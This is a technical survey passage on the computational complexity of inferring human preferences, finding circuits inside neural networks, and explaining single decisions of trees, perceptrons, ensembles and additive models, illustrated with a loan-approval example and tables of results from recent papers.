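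Finding the best pair exactly is tractable if the human has few possible preferences, but having few signals is not enough. Suppose she wants one particular agent to be monitored or in direct contact with a monitored agent. She can send one of ten signals, and the assistant responds by monitoring one agent. They can satisfy every possible wish exactly when there are ten agents such that every other agent is in direct contact with one of them, and deciding whether such a group exists is the Dominating Set problem. If she has only ten possible preferences, there are just 115,975 ways to divide them into groups that share a signal, and for each division, finding the best signals and responses is an easy matching problem.

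**Approximate solutions.** Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in their Minecraft game, which has more than 10^400 possible goals. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. A simulated person working alone completed 71% of a house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the person needed only 158. The assistant built 27% of the house, while assistants trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built at most 7%. In a study with real people, the assistant reduced their work, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The method does not guarantee optimal behavior, and it probably benefits from the regular walls and roofs of houses. A typical case can therefore be much easier than one would expect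 from the number of conceivable goals.

### What behavior cannot reveal

Different rewards can produce exactly the same behavior, even in rational people, so more computing power would not solve every problem in inferring rewards. For example, adding a bonus for entering each state and a matching penalty for leaving it would not change how anyone acts, because the two cancel out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, for a person who is noisily rational in a known way, such bonuses and penalties are the only source of ambiguity.

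Extra information can remove this ambiguity. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves that the reward is unique if the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state. Varied tasks also help. Amin and colleagues show that two rewards lead to the same optimal behavior in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant, which makes no practical difference. A single task may reveal very little. In the two-player games of *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a single pair of strategies gives one fewer equation than the observed player has actions, so a player with five actions gives four equations for perhaps ten unknown weights.

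When a person may be irrational, her reward can remain ambiguous even after she is observed on varied tasks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all her biases. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A taxi passenger who always takes the fastest route may want to save time. She may also want to waste time and be consistently wrong about how to do it, or she may have no preferences and follow a habit. The proof holds even if the observer knows her policy perfectly, so neither more data nor more computation would help. If every reward remains possible, then whatever a machine does for her, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

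Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do to resolve such ambiguity, fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The habit explanation requires little more than a description of the policy, so it is close to the simplest possible. The explanation in which she wants the opposite and always gets it wrong is about as simple as the correct one, since it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner.

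Limiting the reward to a few features does not solve this problem either. Choices that fit someone who always picks the best option under one set of weights also fit someone who always picks the worst option under the same weights with their signs reversed. The taxi example avoided the problem only by assuming that delay was bad and that the passenger's corrections reflected what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation can establish them.

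Their argument that the degenerate explanations are simple is strong, but their argument that the reasonable explanation is more complex is weaker. People's actual preferences and biases might turn out to be the shortest way to generate their behavior. Another objection is that similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe. But even if the reasonable explanation is among the simplest, its reverse is about equally simple.

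In practice, researchers add assumptions about the planner or the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people whose only limitation is that paying attention is costly. A set of linear inequalities tests whether their choices fit this description and gives a range of possible rewards and attention costs. Economists sometimes take the reward as known and infer beliefs instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred how they thought their serves affected their chances of winning.

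*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses data in place of the missing assumption. It trains a model on examples of behavior labeled with the reward behind them, and the model can then infer rewards from similar behavior, however irrational. But someone has to provide the labels, and the model may infer the wrong reward for a person whose mistakes differ from those in the examples.

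## Finding the circuit inside a neural network that produces a behaviour

An overseer often cannot tell what an agent wants from its behavior alone, but if the agent is a neural network, the overseer can also look inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does in terms of its internal computations. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) divides this work into finding a minimal part of the network that is responsible for a behavior and then working out what each component of that part does. The first step, circuit discovery, rests on the hope that a behavior comes from a small subnetwork, or circuit, which people can study without understanding the rest of the network.

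Even a small circuit can be hard to find. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that finding a circuit that is enough to produce a given response is intractable, and so is approximating one, even with a complete map of the connections and no limits on what can be measured or manipulated. Researchers who study brains often assume that incomplete maps and such limits are their main obstacles. AI developers face neither, because they can read every weight and switch off any unit.

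### What an overseer could ask for

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes a range of questions about multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by the connection weights and adds them up, along with a constant called its bias. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's final output is 1 or 0. A circuit is a set of units and the connections among them, and removing a unit means setting its output to zero.

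Suppose a bank uses such a network to approve or reject loan applications, and an overseer wants to know why it rejected one of them. The overseer could ask for any of the following:

- **A sufficient circuit.** Are there at most k units that still produce the rejection when all the others are gone? These units would be a short explanation of the decision.
- **A necessary circuit.** Are there at most k units that include at least one unit from every sufficient circuit? Removing them would break every circuit that can produce the rejection on its own.
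- **Circuit ablation.** Are there at most k units whose removal from the full network changes the decision? A variant called clamping fixes the units at some other value instead of zero.
- **Circuit patching.** Are there at most k units such that copying their values from a run on an approved application turns the rejection into an approval? The overseer could use these units to steer the network.
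- **Circuit robustness.** Given a list of suspect units, does the decision stay the same whichever k or fewer of them the overseer removes? If so, deleting a few suspects will not get rid of the behavior.

Each question has a local version, about given inputs such as this one application, and a global version, about every possible input. A circuit that rejects everybody is locally sufficient for any rejected application, but it does not explain how the network tells applicants apart.

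### Why small circuits are hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues prove that all of these questions are intractable in general. For each question, the last column of the table lists quantities that, even taken together as parameters, do not make it fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT = W[1].

| Question | Given inputs | All inputs | Small quantities that do not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Depth, weights, biases, number of inputs and outputs, circuit size |
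| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | Depth, weights, number of inputs and outputs, circuit size |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard | Depth, weights, biases, number of inputs and outputs, number of units removed |
| Clamping, patching | NP-complete | NP-hard | Depth, weights, biases, number of outputs, number of units changed |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | Depth, weights, biases, number of inputs and outputs, number of units removed |

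(The class coNP mirrors NP. A computer can quickly check a counterexample, here a group of suspects whose removal changes the decision, instead of a solution.)

The proof for sufficient circuits starts from Clique, the problem of finding k agents who all exchange messages with one another. Suppose there are four agents, A to D, with channels A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, and k is 3. The reduction builds a network of ten units in four layers:

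1. One input unit, which outputs 1.
2. One unit for each agent, which copies the input.
3. One unit for each channel, with a bias of −1, so that it outputs 1 only if the units of both its agents do.
4. One output unit with a bias of −2, so that the network outputs 1 only if at least three channel units are on.

In the full network, all four channel units are on and the output is 1. The overseer asks for a sufficient circuit of at most eight units. The circuit must contain the input and output units, which leaves six. At least three of these must be channel units, so at most three can be agent units. Each channel unit needs the units of both its agents, and three agents can have three channels among them only if each pair exchanges messages. The circuit therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of three, in this case A, B and C. Using channel C–D instead of B–C would also require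 the unit for D and bring the total to nine.

For a clique of size k, the circuit has k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units. As the number of agents grows, only the network's width grows. The network still has four layers, one input, one output and weights of 0 or 1, and its biases depend only on k. A fixed-parameter algorithm for all of these quantities together, including circuit size but not width, would therefore give a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique. If width and depth are both small, the whole network is small and a computer can try every subset of its units, though even 31 units have 2.1 billion subsets.

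Sufficient circuits are even harder to find when they have to work for all inputs (the global problem) rather than one given input (the local problem). A computer can check a local answer by running the circuit on the given input, but to check a global answer it may have to compare the circuit with the network on exponentially many inputs. An overseer can translate the local problem into a satisfiability problem and use highly developed solvers. Under standard assumptions, the global problem has no such efficient translation.

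Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit arbitrarily close to the smallest size, or a necessary circuit within any constant factor of the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of algorithm that need only be right most of the time. Counting the sufficient circuits is intractable too, so an overseer cannot easily learn whether they are common enough for a search to find one by chance.

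### Circuits with one known breaking point

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is an easier problem that can be solved quickly. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the network's output and contains at least one known unit whose removal changes that output. The other units may be superfluous, whereas in a minimal circuit removing any unit changes the output.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the search with a toy network. In terms of the loan example, the network's two inputs are whether an applicant has a steady income and whether she is over 60. Unit 1 is on if she has a steady income. Units 2 and 3 are on if she is over 60. Units 4 and 5 are on if exactly one of the two inputs is true, and unit 6 is always off. The network approves the loan if an odd number of units are on. Units 2 and 3 together add either zero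 or two to the count, as do units 4 and 5, so the decision depends only on income.

The algorithm fixes an order for removing units, here from 6 down to 1. The full network gives the right decisions and the empty one does not, so at some point removing one more unit must break a working circuit. A binary search finds such a point.

| Units kept | The circuit approves applicants with | Same as the network? |
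|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | a steady income | Yes |
| 1 to 3 (first test) | a steady income | Yes |
| 1 and 2 (second test) | exactly one of the two facts true | No |
| None | (never approves) | No |

After two tests, the algorithm returns units 1 to 3, with unit 3 as the breaking point. Each test halves the range left to search, so a network with a million units needs about 20 tests. The search still succeeds if the circuits work, fail and work again along the way, because it needs only one place where they stop working. For a given input, each test runs the network once, so the whole search takes polynomial time. A similar search finds quasi-minimal sets of units for patching. The intractable versions have just as many possible circuits, so that number alone does not make them hard.

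The result can be much larger than necessary. Unit 1 alone makes the same decisions as the network. An overseer who read units 1 to 3 as an explanation would find two units that respond to age and might suspect discrimination, although their effects cancel. If the search removed units in the opposite order, it would return the entire network, with unit 1 as the breaking point, and this would still be a valid answer under the definition. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how much it removes. A developer can improve the odds of a smaller result by starting with the units that seem to influence the output least, but this doesn't guarantee one.

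### Other questions with fast answers

**Units that respond to a concept** are easy to find. The overseer supplies some inputs that contain the concept, such as messages that mention a password, and some that do not. A computer runs the network on each input and finds every unit whose output reaches a given threshold on all the inputs that contain the concept and on none of the others. With 1,000 inputs and a million units, this takes a billion comparisons. The computer can also quickly check whether silencing such a unit changes the network's behavior on these inputs. The search will miss a concept that the network represents by a pattern across many units if no single unit separates the two kinds of input.

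Checking **robustness** is tractable for given inputs if few units are suspected of producing the behavior. With h suspected units, there are at most 2^h groups to remove and test, which is about a million for 20 units. An overseer who has narrowed a behavior down to 20 units can therefore determine for certain whether it would survive the deletion of any combination of them on those inputs.

When the circuit must hold for all inputs, the algorithm given by Adolfi and colleagues also requires the network to have few possible inputs, because it tests each group of suspect units on every input. They leave open whether a short list of suspects is enough without that limit. A reduction from 3-SAT shows that it is not, unless P = NP. A small network can evaluate a 3-SAT formula on its inputs and send the result to the output through a single unit. Removing that unit changes the output for some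 input exactly when the formula has a solution, so the problem is intractable even with one suspect.

### Why existing methods sometimes work and sometimes mislead

Most circuit-discovery methods are heuristics. A well-known one from 2023 goes through the network's components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it cannot always find the smallest sufficient circuit unless P = NP.

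Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it nevertheless gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have some of the useful properties of minimal ones. This would also explain its failures. A quasi-minimal circuit can contain many superfluous units, its size can vary greatly with the task and the settings, and nothing ensures that it matches the network on new inputs. Hadad and colleagues support part of this account by proving that removing units one at a time always passes through a quasi-minimal circuit. In the loan network, such a method removes only unit 6, whatever order it follows, because removing any other single unit changes some decision, so it keeps five units even though one would be enough.

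The account is plausible, but Adolfi and colleagues did not test whether the circuits researchers find in practice are quasi-minimal. Even without complexity theory, it is clear why a circuit checked on a few inputs may fail on others. The theory adds that no efficient general method can rule out such failures.

Experiments on language models show both kinds of failure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuit that GPT-2, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The circuit that one common method found using two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a variant with added filler and −0.62 on a variant with three people. The circuit found using the filler variant scored 0.33 on the original two-person sentences, so the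 method had missed a better circuit for them.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that provably match the full network across a continuous range of inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ from a given photograph's by at most a small amount. To test a candidate, they pair the full network with a copy in which only the circuit's components are active, and give both the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about a network for every input in a range. The candidate passes if the verifier can prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The main algorithm starts from the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the remaining circuit still passes.

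The experiments compared this method with a version of the same algorithm that tests each candidate circuit only on sample inputs. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits and filters in the other three networks. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. Each circuit had to work for three images and for the range of inputs around each one.

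| Task | Components in network | Circuit size, samples only | Circuit size, verified | Sample-based circuits that held across the range | Time for a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway position for taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

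All of the verified circuits held across the range, and they were only slightly larger than the sample-based ones. Finding them took longer than the sample-based method, which averaged less than half a second.

Setting removed components to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because some may never output zero in normal operation. In a second set of experiments, Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to work for every combination of values that the removed components can take within the range. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting removed components to zero or to their average value passed this test, depending on the network, while the verified circuits passed by construction.

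**Degrees of minimality.** A verified circuit can still contain unnecessary components. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four guarantees of minimality, which the loan network illustrates. The last column gives the number of tests for each guarantee in a network with n components.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Example | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known unit breaks the circuit | Units 1 to 6 | About log n |
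| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 | At most about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 | n, under a condition |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer units | Unit 1 | No efficient method in general |

For a given input, each test is one run of the network, so even a locally minimal circuit can be found in polynomial time. Local minimality is a considerably stronger guarantee than a single breaking point.

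Removing components one at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The loan network violates this condition, since unit 1 works alone but not together with unit 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the circuit must work for every value the removed components can take across the input range, and if the values that components can take separately can also occur together in any combination.

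**Finding the smallest circuit.** Under the same condition, the smallest circuit can also be found from blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks the match. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is the smallest working circuit. For the digit network, the researchers looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which required testing at most 4,991 groups. The blocking sets they found give a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time method were exactly this size, which proves that they were the smallest possible.

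A restriction on blocking sets would also make the smallest circuit tractable to find, although Hadad and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose the condition holds, the smallest circuit has k components, and every blocking set contains a blocking set of at most d components. The search starts with an empty circuit. Whenever the current circuit fails the test, the components outside it form a blocking set, which at most n further tests can trim to at most d components. One of these must join the circuit, so the search tries each in turn, as the search for a vertex cover tries both ends of a channel. The search tree has at most d^k branches, or about 59,000 if d is 3 and k is 10. Searching that many is feasible if each test is a run of the network, but not if each test is a proof that takes 20 seconds, the average for the digit network. The size of d in bigger networks is unknown.

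The guarantees cover only small regions around three images, far less than the global version of the question requires. The largest network had 72 components, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Verification is itself NP-hard, and they had to limit each attempted proof to 45 seconds.

**Stable circuits.** *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of guarantee, which already works for a language model. It addresses the problem that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change which circuit a method finds. The solution is to run an existing method many times on random selections of the examples and keep a component only if nearly all runs include it. By the paper's formula, if each run omits each example with a probability of 90% and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs,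 then adding, deleting or replacing up to five examples cannot change the decision about that component. This guarantee holds with high statistical confidence, because the number of runs is finite. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than those of the original method, with equal or better accuracy. The method scales because it needs no verifier, but it guarantees only that the circuit stays the same, not that it matches the network.

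### How far the hardness results apply

Nobody trains a network to encode a clique problem, so trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. For example, they may be redundant. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but the overseer must then choose among many competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues think trained networks probably lack helpful structure, because existing methods so often return unfaithful or conflicting circuits. This evidence is weak, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

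There are also signs that trained networks are easier than the worst case. One is the provably smallest circuits found in the digit network, though a network of 31 neurons is weak evidence about one with billions. Another comes from *MechRL* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train an agent that removes connections from a network until only a circuit remains. The agent found faithful circuits for all twelve behaviors in its training and for new ones, without a fresh search for each. If finding each circuit were a separate hard problem, practice on some should not help with others. But the circuits only had to be faithful, and nothing shows that they were the smallest.

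The proofs are about multilayer perceptrons, but today's language models are transformers. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results also bear on searches for circuits of individual neurons in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. Many researchers instead search among larger components, such as attention heads, which move information between words. This leaves fewer candidate circuits, but 100 components still have about 10^30 subsets, and the proofs do not settle whether these coarser searches are hard. The binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit works unchanged on these larger components, because it only requires removing components and running the network.

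The hardness results also require the circuit to match the network exactly, while researchers usually accept a circuit whose outputs are close enough on average. This tolerance makes no difference in the worst case, because the networks in the proofs output either 0 or 1, so an error smaller than 1 on a single input means the outputs are identical. Tolerance might help when outputs vary continuously, but Adolfi and colleagues leave this open. They point out that some NP-hard problems become easy when fractions are allowed instead of whole numbers, while others stay just as hard. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* relaxes the circuit instead of the output, by giving each connection a numerical degree of membership. This avoids some of the difficulty of choosing a subset, but the overseer no longer gets a short list of components to inspect.

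## Explaining single decisions of simple and complex models

An overseer can ask which facts about a case led to a model's decision, rather than which part of a network produced it. Such an explanation refers only to the model's inputs, so it applies to every type of model. Many people in machine learning believe that simple models, such as decision trees, are interpretable and that neural networks are not. If this also holds for the computation needed to find explanations, restricting the type of model should make that computation tractable.

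### Three questions about a rejected application

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 4 points for a steady income, 3 for having missed no payments, 2 for owning a home and 1 for having savings. It approves anyone with at least 6 points. One applicant has savings and has missed no payments, but she has no steady income and no home. She gets 4 points, so the bank rejects her. She could ask three questions:

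- **What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?** One change is enough, since owning a home would bring her to 6 points.
- **What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision?** Anyone with no steady income and no home gets at most 4 points, whatever else is true. Neither fact is enough alone. Researchers call such a set a *sufficient reason*.
- **How many ways of completing a partial description lead to approval?** If the bank knows only that someone has no steady income, one of the eight possible completions leads to approval. With a steady income, six of the eight do.

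*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) determines how hard these questions are for perceptrons, multilayer perceptrons and decision diagrams. A perceptron, such as the bank's scorecard, adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is the kind of neural network discussed in the section on circuits. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that never repeats a question on the same path, and a decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin.

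| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Is a given set sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

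(A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.)

The first two questions are easy for perceptrons because a computer can rank the facts by how many points each could still add. For the rejected applicant, income comes first with 4 points and home second with 2. Changing facts in this order gives the smallest change, and fixing them in this order gives the smallest sufficient reason. Counting completions is harder because it requires counting the combinations of points that reach the threshold. This is easy if the points are small whole numbers. Otherwise, a fast algorithm can approximate the count within any chosen margin.

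A decision tree that makes the same decisions as the scorecard has three paths to approval:

| Path to approval | Where the applicant differs |
|---|---|
| Steady income, no missed payments | Income |
| Steady income, missed payments, home | Income, payments, home |
| No steady income, no missed payments, home, savings | Home |

The row with the fewest differences gives the smallest change. A sufficient reason has to block all three paths, so it must include at least one difference from every row, here income and home. In a large tree, finding the smallest such set of facts is NP-hard. Counting the approved applicants is easy because the paths never overlap. The paths cover four, two and one of the 16 possible applicants, so the bank would approve seven.

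In the table, neural networks are never easier to explain than the other two types and are usually harder, which supports the common belief about them. The table does not settle which of the simpler types is more interpretable, because counting is easier for trees and finding sufficient reasons is easier for perceptrons.

### Shallow and deep networks

All the hardness results for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers. To separate shallow from deep networks, Barceló and colleagues took the number of changes as a parameter. For networks whose weights have limited precision, they compared the smallest-change problem with a hierarchy of classes that resembles W[1], W[2] and so on but is built from majority votes. With 3t + 3 layers, the problem is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. It therefore belongs to level 10 for networks with six layers and is hard for level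 11 for networks with 36. If the levels differ, as theorists believe, explaining the 36-layer networks is strictly harder.

Shallow networks can still be hard to explain. For example, a network with one hidden layer can check whether the agents in a team's monitoring plan form a dominating set. Each input records whether the team monitors one agent. Each hidden unit corresponds to an agent and turns on if the team monitors neither that agent nor any of its contacts. The network accepts the plan if no hidden unit is on. It rejects the plan of monitoring nobody, and the smallest set of inputs that must change to reverse this decision is a smallest dominating set. Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is therefore W[2]-hard in the number of changed inputs, even for networks with one hidden layer.

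Small sufficient reasons are also hard to find in such networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, among others, for the finding that the problem remains hard with a single hidden layer. The problem is hard because such a network can evaluate a 3-SAT formula. It has one hidden unit per clause, which turns on if the clause is false, and it rejects an assignment if any unit is on. The empty set is a sufficient reason for a rejection exactly when the network rejects every assignment, meaning the formula has no solution. Even deciding whether a reason of size zero exists is therefore intractable.

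The two depth results are compatible because they concern different questions. A proposed change can be checked with a single run of the network, so trying every group of up to k changes takes about n^k runs at any depth. Extra layers make it less likely that anyone will find a much better method. A sufficient reason must hold for every possible completion, so checking even one candidate can be intractable. Removing the hidden layers altogether, which leaves a perceptron, makes both questions tractable.

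### Trees, rule lists and past decisions

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes which parameters help in explaining the decisions of other models that people consider transparent, such as rule lists, where the first rule that applies determines the decision.

Rule lists are harder to explain than trees. A list can imitate the 3-SAT network with one rule per clause, which rejects any applicant whose facts make that clause false, and a last rule that approves everyone else. Each clause's rule has only three conditions, but finding an applicant the list approves means solving the formula. In a tree, a computer can instead check the paths one by one. It can also quickly find a sufficient reason from which no fact can be dropped, by removing facts one at a time, but even this is intractable for rule lists.

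The table gives the main restrictions that make each problem fixed-parameter tractable. An ensemble is a group of models that decides by majority vote.

| Model | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None needed | Few approving or few rejecting leaves |
| One rule list | Few rules, or short rules and few changes | Few rules |
| Ensemble of trees | Few trees with few leaves each | Few trees with few leaves each |
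| Ensemble of rule lists | Few lists with few rules each | Few lists with few rules each |

Limiting the size of the explanation is not enough by itself in any of the cases that need a restriction. For a single tree, finding a sufficient reason of k facts is W[1]-hard, although trying every set of k facts takes polynomial time for each fixed k. For a rule list, even that method fails because checking a single candidate set is intractable.

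Limiting both a tree's depth and the size of the reason also makes the problem tractable, although Ordyniak and colleagues do not list depth as a parameter. If no path has more than d questions, each row of differences has at most d entries. The search used for Vertex Cover then needs at most d^k branches to find a reason of k facts, or 1,000 for a tree ten questions deep and a reason of three facts.

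The same search works when the overseer cannot see the model and has only a table of past decisions. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, by Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, gives the example of a rejected loan application. Income and age explain the rejection if no approved applicant had the same income and age. Each approved applicant now corresponds to a row listing the features on which they differ from the rejected one. The problem is W[2]-hard when only the explanation is small and NP-hard when only the rows are short, but it is fixed-parameter tractable when the explanation is small and the rows are short. The paper notes that examples in real data tend to differ in surprisingly few features, which makes this one of the more practical restrictions. However, the explanation covers only recorded cases, so the model might still approve a new applicant with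 the same income and age.

### Ensembles

Ensembles are popular because they are often more accurate than a single model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that ensembles of trees or perceptrons are as hard to explain as neural networks on all the questions in Barceló and colleagues' table, even if every member of the ensemble has a small constant size.

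For an ensemble with a fixed number of decision trees, finding the smallest change, checking a sufficient reason and counting completions all take polynomial time. A computer can attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, to build a single tree that makes the same decisions. Three trees with 100 leaves each produce at most a million leaves, while 100 trees with eight leaves each could produce 10^90. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, because it is already hard for one tree. A designer who wants explainable decisions therefore has reason to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

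Explaining the decisions of an ensemble is intractable even with only two perceptrons. Suppose two scorecards use the same points, but one approves totals of at least 1,000 and the other approves totals of at most 1,000. Both approve an applicant only if her total is exactly 1,000. To find out whether anyone can be approved, the bank has to solve Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of choosing numbers that add up to a given total. The problem is hard only when the numbers are large or very precise. If the points are small whole numbers, a computer can list every pair of totals that an applicant could get from two scorecards.

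### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces the scorecard's fixed points with a separate curve for each input. For example, the points for income might rise steeply at first and then level off. The model adds the points from all the curves. Researchers commonly regard it as interpretable because they can plot each curve.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) found that the difficulty of explaining these models depends on the types of input and curve. The scorecard's ranking method still works if a computer can find the highest and lowest points on each curve. When every input has only a few possible values, the computer can check each curve at all of them, so finding the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason is tractable for any type of curve. With continuous inputs, both tasks remain tractable if the curves are splines, which consist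 of simple polynomial pieces. They become intractable if a neural network or a tree ensemble computes each curve, because finding its highest or lowest point is then hard. A bank could avoid this problem by sorting incomes into a few bands before giving them to the model.

Shapley values are a popular way of dividing credit for a model's output among its inputs, by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. How hard they are to compute depends on the type of output. For an additive model with splines or short lists of values, computing them for the applicant's score takes polynomial time if the inputs are independent. Computing them for the yes-or-no decision is #P-complete, because the threshold means that the inputs' effects no longer add up.

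Bassan and colleagues (2026) give a practical method for the hard case in which neural networks compute the curves. A verifier, like those that certify circuits, first narrows down how far each curve can push the score towards the opposite decision. Each curve's network is small and has only one input, so these proofs take comparatively little compute. Once the inputs are in order, a binary search finds the smallest sufficient reason. The comparison method removes inputs one at a time and guarantees only that no single remaining input is unnecessary. The ranges in the table cover the two orders in which it removed inputs.

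| Data | Inputs in reason, new method | Inputs in reason, one at a time | Time, new method | Time, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3–16.6 | 36 s | 635–637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8–12.4 | 133 s | 408–474 s |
| Home equity loans | 5.6 | 9.5–15.6 | 318 s | 146–250 s |

The new method gave shorter reasons on all three data sets but was slower on the third. Its guarantee covers a limited range of values around each case. People usually interpret these models by sampling points on each curve, which can miss a narrow peak. When the researchers replaced each proof with 1,000 samples, the method took only five to seven seconds on the two financial data sets, but at most 31% of its reasons were provably sufficient.

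### Simple models with hard questions

Even the bank's scorecard can be hard to analyze. A reader can see how many points savings are worth but may not be able to tell whether those points ever change a decision. Here they do, but only because 3 points for payments and 2 for a home add up to 5, one short of the threshold. With many inputs, searching for such a combination is again Subset Sum. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that deciding whether an input is redundant is coNP-complete for additive models whose inputs each have a short list of possible values.

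Test data can understate how many features a model's decisions depend on. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines a decision tree that recognizes handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The larger check was feasible because the tree divides the possible inputs into a manageable number of regions, one for each leaf, and a computer can compare these regions instead of individual inputs.

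Whether a simple model is interpretable therefore depends on the model and the question, and being easy to read is not enough. Trees and scorecards have a structure that lets a computer rule out many inputs at once. Rule lists and pairs of scorecards can lack it, even though a person can understand every rule and every point value. Conversely, a computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that alters the decision of a tree with a million leaves, even though nobody could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their complexity-based measure is the right definition of interpretability, because most definitions depend on what people can understand.

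### Faster explanations for ordinary networks

Finding even a rough approximation of the smallest sufficient reason is intractable for ordinary neural networks. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of n^0.49 of the smallest, where n is the number of inputs (a factor of about 91 for 10,000 inputs). Researchers therefore either accept reasons from which no single input can be dropped or give up the guarantee of sufficiency.

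Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, take the first approach. Removing inputs one at a time requires a separate proof for each input, so they run the proofs on a smaller network made by merging units that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so any reason sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a proof fails because the merging was too coarse, the method splits some units again and retries. The method cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image data sets. With a limit of 100 seconds per handwritten digit, the average reason had 204 pixels instead of 409. Traffic signs still took nearly three hours per image. Two popular sampling methods were usually much faster, but at most 25% of their reasons were sufficient.

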